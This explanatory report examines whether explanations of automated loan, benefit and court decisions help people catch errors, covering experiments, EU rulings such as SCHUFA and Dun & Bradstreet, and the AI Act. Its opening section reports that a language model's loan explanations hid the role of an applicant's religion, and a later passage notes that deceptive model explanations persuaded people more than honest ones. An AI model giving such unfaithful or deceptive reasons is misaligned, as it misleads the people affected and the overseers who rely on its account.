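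*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such omissions in seven language models deciding on loans, job applications and student admissions. Karvonen and Marks (2025) had tested models' hiring decisions for biases they chose by hand. Arcuschin and colleagues instead had another language model read some of the applications and suggest details that might influence a decision. For each detail, they made two versions of each application that differed only in that detail, and compared the decisions. If a detail has no effect, changing it should turn approvals into refusals about as often as refusals into approvals. They counted a detail as a hidden bias if one direction was clearly more common and the model cited the detail as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the changed decisions.

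Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025, approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It didn't mention religion as a reason in either case. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem, but in the approval it treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's other strengths. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In the hiring test, several models favoured women or applicants with names associated with black Americans by roughly three to five points.

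When a detail produced a hidden bias in one model but not in another, the second model had usually been influenced too but had said so. "Bias" here means any systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair, and newer models may behave differently. But the loan example shows why reading a model's reasons isn't enough to check them. High debt is a good reason to refuse a loan, and other strengths can be a good reason to grant one, so each letter would seem reasonable to the person who received it, and the problem would show up only when someone compared the two.

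Lena can't make that comparison with one letter, but the lender could, by running applications through the model again with a single detail changed. It would need many applications, because an effect of 3.7 percentage points is far too small to spot in a handful. Over 100,000 applications, the model would approve about 3,700 more with the favoured detail than without it.

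## Do explanations help people tell good decisions from bad ones?

Lena can't tell from one plausible letter whether the lender's decision was sound, but the letter may still make her trust the decision more. Explanations may raise people's trust in every decision, sound or not. They improve calibration only if they make people trust sound decisions more and unsound ones less.

To find out which has happened, researchers have to include decisions that they know are wrong. Suppose they show volunteers a series of benefit decisions, some right and some wrong, along with each claimant's payslips. One group sees only the decisions and two others see them with different kinds of explanation. Everyone says which decisions they would accept. These results are invented:

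| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound decisions accepted | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Unsound decisions accepted | 50% | 65% | 30% |

Both explanations raise acceptance of sound decisions by 15 points. The reassuring explanation also raises acceptance of unsound decisions by 15 points, so it does not help people tell the two kinds of decision apart. A researcher who tested only sound decisions would see no difference between the explanations.

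It isn't enough to count how often people are right, either. Let $p$ be the share of decisions that are sound, and suppose that an explanation raises acceptance by $\Delta_s$ for sound decisions and $\Delta_u$ for unsound ones. The share of correct judgements then changes by

$$p\,\Delta_s-(1-p)\,\Delta_u$$

A reassuring explanation might make people 15 percentage points more likely to accept a decision, whether or not the decision is sound. If half the decisions are sound, people's accuracy in judging them does not change ($0.5\times15-0.5\times15=0$). If 80 per cent are sound, their accuracy rises by 9 points ($0.8\times15-0.2\times15=9$). An explanation that only makes people more compliant will therefore look helpful whenever the program is usually right.

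### Losing in an imaginary court

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, others how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation, according to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

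Explanations raised cognitive trust (confidence that the process was reliable) from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and affective trust, which is more emotional, from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Perceived respect accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust, as Tyler's work on fair procedures might suggest. The middle of the scale is 4, so even with an explanation people were roughly neutral about the process and still leaned towards appealing.

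The press release describes groups that got different explanations, but it doesn't describe any difference in whether the ruling was right. The results therefore can't show whether the explanations helped people tell right rulings from wrong ones or only reassured them. The participants also had no real case, so they had no facts of their own to check the ruling against.

When explanations lead fewer people to appeal court rulings, it matters whether the rulings they stop challenging are correct. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, half of the losers appeal. With explanations, 40 per cent appeal, whether or not the ruling was wrong. The court hears 100 fewer appeals, but the number of wrong rulings that nobody challenges rises from 50 to 60. If the explanations had deterred only people whose rulings were correct, the court could have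 been spared the same 100 appeals and still heard all 50 appeals against wrong rulings.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* argues for letting people contest rulings because doing so corrects errors and respects their dignity. An explanation could therefore make people feel respected while making them less likely to contest a ruling, even though the option to contest exists partly out of respect for them.

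Trust also depends on whether the result is favourable. Pfeuffer, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, reports an online experiment in which 929 people judged AI systems that allocate resources. The scenarios varied in how transparent the system was and whether the result was favourable. A favourable result was the strongest single predictor of trust, perceived fairness and acceptance.

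Researchers know much less about people whose own cases are being decided. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of the effects on anyone whose case had gone through an AI-assisted process. Evaluators had instead studied the systems' operators. Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors also mostly test people who receive AI advice about somebody or something else.

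### When the program is wrong

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations helped users. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those experiments was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. People would have done better if they had always followed the AI, so anything that made them follow it more often would have looked like an improvement.

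Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On every task, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. But explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only how confident the AI was. They made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would happen if explanations reassured people in both cases. The two effects nearly cancelled out.

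The researchers also tried explaining the AI's second choice whenever it was unsure of its first. People then showed signs of relying on the AI more appropriately, but their final answers didn't become significantly more accurate.

A model that people can read, like the ones Rudin recommends, might help more. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people, most of them helped by a model, estimated the prices of New York flats. The model used either two features of a flat (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and only some people could see its formula. Both versions predicted the same prices for ordinary flats.

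People who saw the two-item formula were the best at guessing the model's predicted price. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-item model and couldn't see the formula. They would have done better to follow the model more closely on ordinary flats, where it was more accurate than they were.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, whether or not anyone would want three of them in a one-bedroom flat, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high.

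The later experiments suggest this happened because the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the flat's odd layout. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note saying that the flat was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

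Letting an auditor study a formula for a week may still make sense, but an official with two minutes for Dana's file might do better with one line saying that two months' wages arrived on the same day.

### Hundreds of experiments together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever was better alone. Compared with that baseline, working together improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better.

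Their newer project, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The pattern is much the same as in 2024, although the two projects share almost no studies.

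The gains over people working alone were larger when the AI's answers came with explanations. This is some evidence that explanations help, but explanations that merely reassure people could also produce gains, because where the AI is better than people, they improve simply by following it more often. The researchers call the finding exploratory, since the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. They also found that online workers hired for small tasks gained less from AI than other participants, so results from such workers may not carry over to trained officials.

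### Explanations in fluent prose

Language models can explain a decision in ordinary sentences, which most people find easier to understand than a chart of weights. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Some also saw the model's explanation, which the researchers had prompted it to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

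None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but much of that increase was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down, and people followed them less readily than the milder ones, perhaps because the persuasion was excessive. GPT-4o, which wrote the explanations, was already out of date when the experiment ended. The researchers compared its explanations with those of newer models and expected similar results, but they didn't test the newer ones on people.

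A clearer explanation might still have helped people understand the model, even if it didn't improve their decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Martens and co-authors in which stories written by a language model greatly improved people's understanding of another model's reasoning but didn't affect whether they agreed with its decisions.

An explanation can also be convincing without being honest. In an experiment by Danry and co-authors, deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did.

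### When people can check the answer

Explanations seem to help more when people can check them easily. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of problem. In the first experiment, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone and 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. Seeing its explanation as well did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8 per cent, but raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

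The results were very different for LSAT questions. The researchers chose questions so that the AI, ChatGPT-5, was right about 60 per cent of them, and divided 80 people into four groups:

| What people saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
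| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped people both accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. People who saw the explanations did better than the AI alone, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

This is the best result for explanations among these experiments, but it needs repeating. Each group had only 20 people, and Bansal and colleagues, with far more participants, found no advantage for explanations over stated confidence on LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting errors, which looks like a copying mistake. Still, the quality of the explanations may account for some of the difference between the two results. The experts' explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' earlier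 experiment, and people who saw them did significantly worse than people who saw ChatGPT-5's.

Whether an explanation helps probably also depends on the type of problem, because some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can catch a misstated premise by rereading the question. Checking an explanation of a visual puzzle may require solving most of the puzzle again.

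In other tasks, people need outside evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on whether claims were true. Participants could open two source documents for each claim, and had to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research. One group got an explanation that only restated the verdict and how certain the AI was. The others got explanations of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty.

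Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful thing they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those with real explanations used the documents less, but turned to them when an explanation seemed inadequate. Finding something useful doesn't mean that people judged better with it. Warren and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. But people opened those sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, and the researchers had picked good ones. A list of impressive but irrelevant sources might have been just as reassuring.

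Dana and Lena can easily check the facts in their letters, such as the dates of two wage payments or a missed payment, against their own records. But Lena has no easy way to check whether her address should count. Explanations that people can verify are therefore much better at exposing wrong facts than bad rules.

### Error rates, probabilities and training

A program's overall error rate can't help anyone pick out its wrong decisions, because the rate is the same for every decision. It could help people decide how much to rely on the program overall, but they may not use it well. In the first puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues told participants that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. People working alone were right only 37 per cent of the time, so participants would have done best to accept every AI answer if the AI's rate held. Instead, they were right about half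 the time. The more confident they had been in their own answer, the less willing they were to switch.

A probability for each case is potentially more useful, because it can warn people about particular answers. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people made better decisions with information about a model's uncertainty than with a prediction alone. In a second puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 100 people, those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16.2 per cent. But the differences between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and on the LSAT questions probabilities did no better than the bare answer. Probabilities can also mislead people. For example, if the program gave a 95 per cent probability that Dana had committed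 fraud, the official would be less likely to telephone her employer.

The most accurate method in the second puzzle experiment left some of the answers to the AI. Cohen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of accepting the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart and keeping the participant's answer otherwise. It would have been 69.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent for people who saw the probabilities and made every choice themselves. The calculation used the same participants' answers, so the method needs a fresh test. It would also be a risky way to decide benefit claims, because nobody would check the cases in which the program was confident but wrong.

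None of these experiments tested general education about AI. The closest was the practice Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave their participants, who estimated the prices of ten flats and saw the true price after each. Those with a model also had to answer a question about how it worked. They still overestimated the prices of the unusual flats. A specific note about the odd layout did more to help people who could see the formula.

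Reminders may help too. According to Marusich and colleagues, Bo and co-authors found that a disclaimer that stayed on screen tended to help people rely on a language model more appropriately. Some other measures reduced reliance on wrong answers but made people slower. For the official who opens Dana's file, the most useful training might be a warning, shown beside the mark, that the program often misclassifies late wages as undeclared income.

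## What explanation does the law require?

Although an agency can choose whether to warn its officials about late wages, the law may determine what it has to tell Dana. If she lives in the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much information that was, until a dispute over a cheap phone contract reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

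### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. It did so because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells automated credit assessments, had rated her a bad risk. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment.

According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company went to court instead, claiming that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told CK. It had told her only her score and that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR, and the ruling became final. But when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city replied that the company had done enough, although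 the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

CK challenged the city in Vienna's administrative court, which found clear signs that the company's information was wrong. The information suggested that she had very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. The company seemed to have explained a different result from the one that led to the refusal.

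The Vienna court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed the facts about CK that the company had used, the formula, the value it gave each fact, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled her to all of it.

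### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

In February 2025 the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. Lawyers had doubted whether this right existed, because the GDPR explicitly mentions it only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. The CJEU derived it from the purpose of the information people can request under Article 15 about the logic of an automated decision. Article 22 lets people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

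The expert's formula would not have been enough, and CK may not be entitled to it. In paragraph 59, the CJEU held that a company doesn't meet its duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also can't claim that its system is too complicated to explain. It must describe what it did so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how it used them.

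Lena's lender could probably meet this requirement by sending her its formula with a few words of explanation, since the formula has only four terms and she can check the sum by hand. A lender that uses a neural network to combine three hundred items would have to explain its decision another way, because she couldn't interpret the network's weights.

In paragraph 62, the CJEU said the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. On that paragraph alone, the lender might tell Lena that she would have got the loan with an income of €40,000 and leave out the rule about her address. But the lender must also let her see which of her data it used, so the letter would have to mention the address and the missed payment. The ruling does not require the lender to show that years at an address predict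 repayment, or to tell her how often it wrongly refuses people like her.

The word "actually" could be the hardest part of the ruling to comply with. An explanation that reproduces an unreadable model's results in 90 per cent of cases does not describe the principles the lender applied in the other 10 per cent. A letter written by a language model also fails if it attributes a refusal to the applicant's debts when a sentence about her religion changed the result. The CJEU considered neither situation, and courts may well tolerate some approximation, since any short account of a complicated system leaves things out.

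The Vienna court also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation. The CJEU gave her less than the expert had proposed. She can check the data about herself, because Article 15 separately entitles her to a copy. She can also ask for the credit profile that the company made for the phone operator, and the company must explain why that profile differs from the result it gave her. This would expose the mismatch in her case. But a customer has little chance of discovering by herself that an explanation is false if it is plausible and matches her profile.

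### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law had helped the company by denying people, as a rule, access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can order full or partial disclosure, but it should not leave the person with nothing.

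Suppose Lena's lender regards its points as secret. A court could let it withhold the numbers but make it tell her that a short time at an address lowers the score. She could no longer calculate her score, but a judge, perhaps with an expert's help, could compare the lender's explanation with the real formula. For most people this is a better check than receiving the formula themselves. However, this check happens only once there is a dispute, which can take years. The CJEU ruled in CK's case more than five years after she had won a final ruling in Austria.

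### When a score counts as the decision

The fuller duty to explain applies to the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. A company that calculates scores can therefore try to avoid the duty by arguing that it only supplies a number and that its customers make the decisions.

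After a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, the German credit agency SCHUFA told her that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. It gave her her score and a rough explanation of how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. Hesse's data protection commissioner took no action against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU rejected the agency's argument. It held that calculating a score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

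The CJEU was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank had made a decision, OQ could not demand the logic behind her score from SCHUFA. She could ask the bank, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty to explain on the organisation that can fulfil it. CK's case was on hold until this ruling, which was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

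The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that holds even if nobody complains, so such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies. An organisation may make a fully automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and protects her rights. In each case she must be able to give her side, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

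The CJEU gave no percentage, so it remains unclear how strongly a bank must rely on a score. The score clearly decides the outcome if the bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below a certain level. But if the bank lends to half of them after looking at their savings, its own judgement seems to account for much of the decision. Many lenders will be somewhere between these two cases.

Dana's case is harder than OQ's because an official stopped her payment, so the agency can say that a person made the decision. If officials nearly always stop the payment when they see a mark, she can reply that the mark is the real decision. SCHUFA supports her, because the CJEU did not want organisations to avoid Article 22 by calling the automated step mere preparation. But the ruling concerned two separate companies, one of which couldn't explain the other's score. Dana's agency runs its own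 program and could explain the mark whoever made the decision. Even if she won on this point, a law might allow the agency's automated decision, since recital 71 mentions fraud detection as something a law may authorise.

### Changes under discussion

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU rules on technology. One amendment would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would have widened the contract exception considerably, since a bank employee, for example, can nearly always decide on a loan. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European digital rights group, the changes to the structure of Article 22 seemed to have disappeared from the first compromise text that national governments discussed.

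Those governments, meeting as the Council of the EU, agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that an organisation could treat a request for data as excessive if it proved "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. That shouldn't affect one request from Dana, even if she copies it from an advice centre's template. The Council also wants to relax some duties to inform people in low-risk situations. An earlier draft kept those duties in full for employers and public authorities, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

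None of this is law yet. In late November 2026, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. Until the negotiations finish, the existing Articles 15 and 22 apply, and negotiators could still restore the amendment to Article 22.

### A second right, in the AI Act

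The AI Act (EU, 2024) created a separate right to an explanation that applies whether or not a human took part in the decision. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system. Annex III lists the relevant uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

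Dana could use this right even if the official had thought hard about her claim. The agency would have to tell her what role the AI system played in the procedure and give her the main elements of the decision. The explanation CK won covers how a company turned her data into a score. Dana might instead learn that the official saw the mark and stopped the payment without calling her employer, and she could use that in an appeal whatever the program's logic was.

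Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it adds to the GDPR rather than replacing it. It also covers only AI systems, and the Act's preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. If the program at Dana's agency just compares two earnings figures, it is probably not an AI system, and neither was Robodebt's averaging. Article 86 may therefore not cover the programs that are easiest to explain.

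It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In June 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus, which delayed much of the Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. But Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define and regulate high-risk systems, won't apply to the uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the delay doesn't explicitly cover it.

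Dana could argue that the right already exists because the EU postponed particular sections but not Article 86. The agency can check that Annex III lists benefit decisions without using the postponed rules. The delay was partly due to late technical standards, and the agency can write her a letter without them. The agency could answer that a system isn't high-risk just because its use appears in the annex. Article 6 is what makes those systems high-risk, and it exempts some that pose little risk, but it is in the postponed part. No authoritative ruling or guidance answers the question, so it is best to treat it as unsettled.

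Even if Dana is right, the delay makes Article 86 harder to use. The postponed sections require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and require developers to give deployers the information they need to interpret the system's output. Until December 2027, Dana may not know that such a system was involved in her case, and the agency may not know enough to explain its output if she asks.

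### Other countries

The United States has required explanations for credit refusals since long before modern AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The rule applies whether a person or a program refused her. The lender can't simply say that her score was too low. The official commentary allows the lender to choose the reasons by, for example, finding the items on which she fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For Lena, that would be the missed payment.

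The American notice is easy to send and read, but it can give very little information. The same commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short, or how many more years Lena would have needed. Because the right was designed for credit, it also doesn't help Dana.

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most fully automated decisions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about significant fully automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as fully automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules still apply if an official approves every mark without reading it.

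Australian law covers a broad range of automated decisions but requires little detail about them. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use to make decisions that could significantly affect people. This includes decisions that a program substantially helps a human to make. But a privacy policy is the same for everyone. The packer with the false Robodebt debt might have learned from one that a program used her income data, but not that it had divided her yearly earnings by 26.

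The table shows what these laws offer Lena, if a program refused her loan with no human involved, and what they offer Dana, in whose case an official acted on a mark.

| | Lena | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | An explanation if she asks | The same, if the mark in effect settled the matter |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Little beyond the GDPR | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision, if the right applies yet and the program counts as high-risk AI |
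| US credit rules | The main reasons, or notice that she can ask for them | Nothing |
| UK | Information and a chance to contest | The same, if the official had no meaningful involvement |
| Australia | A general statement in a privacy policy | A general statement in a privacy policy |

### How many people get an explanation

Critics complain that these rights cover few decisions, and the most obvious reason is the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. An organisation can avoid the article by giving an employee a real say in each case. The law may intend this, but the affected person then has a weaker claim to an explanation, whether or not the employee catches any mistakes.

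Many people who are entitled to an explanation will never ask for one. Suppose a lender's program refuses 10,000 applicants, all with this right. If a fifth of them know they can ask and one in 20 of those does, the lender receives 100 requests. If it answers 60 properly, only 60 of the 10,000 get the explanation the law requires. These numbers are invented, but low awareness is a real problem. Most people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey hadn't heard of AI being used to assess welfare claims, and someone who doesn't know about a program is unlikely to ask how it works. To address this, the GDPR requires organisations to tell people about fully automated decision-making when they obtain their data, but this notice may come long before the decision, in a document few people read.

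It is difficult to say how often organisations comply when people ask for an explanation, because court cases cover only the disputes that somebody pursued, leaving out the requests that companies answered properly and the people who gave up. Still, the two leading cases are discouraging. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both relied on trade secrecy to withhold details, and in each case a public authority accepted that the company had done enough. Enforcement of the AI Act is also starting slowly. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its account, several EU countries had yet to appoint authorities to supervise some of the systems the Act covers.

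CK's persistence may still help people who never go to court, because the CJEU's interpretation of the GDPR binds every national court in the EU that faces a similar question. A regulator or an adviser can rely on it against other companies without arguing the same question again. In Australia, by contrast, tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging in one claimant's case didn't bind the agency in the next. CK herself had to go back to the court in Vienna, because the CJEU interprets the law but leaves national judges to decide the dispute.

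## Do human review and appeal correct wrong decisions?

The CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation so that she could contest the decision, and the GDPR also lets people ask for a human to intervene. But somebody has to notice a mistake before either right can lead to a correction. An official may notice it while reviewing the program's output, before the decision takes effect, or the affected person may challenge the decision afterwards.

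### The official who is supposed to catch mistakes

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they can't. Requiring a review that doesn't catch errors can make a faulty program look safe enough to adopt. It also gives the agency and the developer someone to blame. Dana's agency could say that the program only made a suggestion and that the official made the mistake.

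In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) report an online experiment in which 292 people chose whether to take recommendations for a prediction task from an algorithm or an equally accurate person. Some had to accept the recommendation as it stood, while others could adjust it. The chance to adjust made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm. But they were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, and Sele and Chugunova conclude that human involvement made the decisions worse.

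Professionals may not do much better. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group decided alone, a second had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The third group still followed their AI's advice as often as the second group followed the fair AI's.

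Participants earned more if the people they chose performed well, so they, like real employers and lenders, had a reason to follow any AI that seemed accurate. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

### When judges overrule a program

Experiments like these can't show how officials behave when they decide real cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city. A program estimated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

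Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers couldn't check each override against what happened next. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the behaviour of people whom lenient judges had released to estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the program at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't count as less accurate merely for being more lenient. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, for example, they compared her results with those of releasing the 80 per cent whom the program rated least risky.

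On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the program, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing whom to override at random. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they also depend on where police look, but the results were similar for missed court dates alone.

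How often officials overrule the program therefore doesn't show whether they catch its errors. In the earlier example, the program flagged 5,850 claimants, of whom 900 were frauds and 4,950 were honest. If officials cleared 18 per cent of the flags at random, they would clear 891 honest people and 162 frauds, and the agency could truthfully report that its staff had overruled the program more than a thousand times.

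The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the program. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the program lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events, becoming much more likely to detain low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for serious violence while on release.

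### Other officials, other results

Studies of child welfare workers are more encouraging. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites one study of the Allegheny County screening tool in which workers' judgement narrowed the gap between the rates at which black and white children were selected for investigation from 20 to 9 per cent. In another study, hotline workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Discretion had the opposite effect in Kentucky, where judges replaced recommended bail terms with harsher ones more often for black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

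Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that were about equally accurate but placed more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. They then randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw. Seeing the more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission.

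This is good news for anyone who gets the less favourable model. But the experiment measured whether decisions depended on the score, not whether they were right, and officers who ignored the scores completely would have produced the same result. The university also used the scores only to help direct officers' attention, never as a cut-off. The mark on Dana's claim is an accusation, so it puts much more pressure on an official.

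People can often agree with a program without being influenced by it. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, an American bail tool, followed them 70 per cent of the time. But in a randomised trial described by Lee and colleagues, giving judges the tool had little overall effect on their decisions. Presumably they would have decided most of those cases the same way without it.

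### What a reviewer needs

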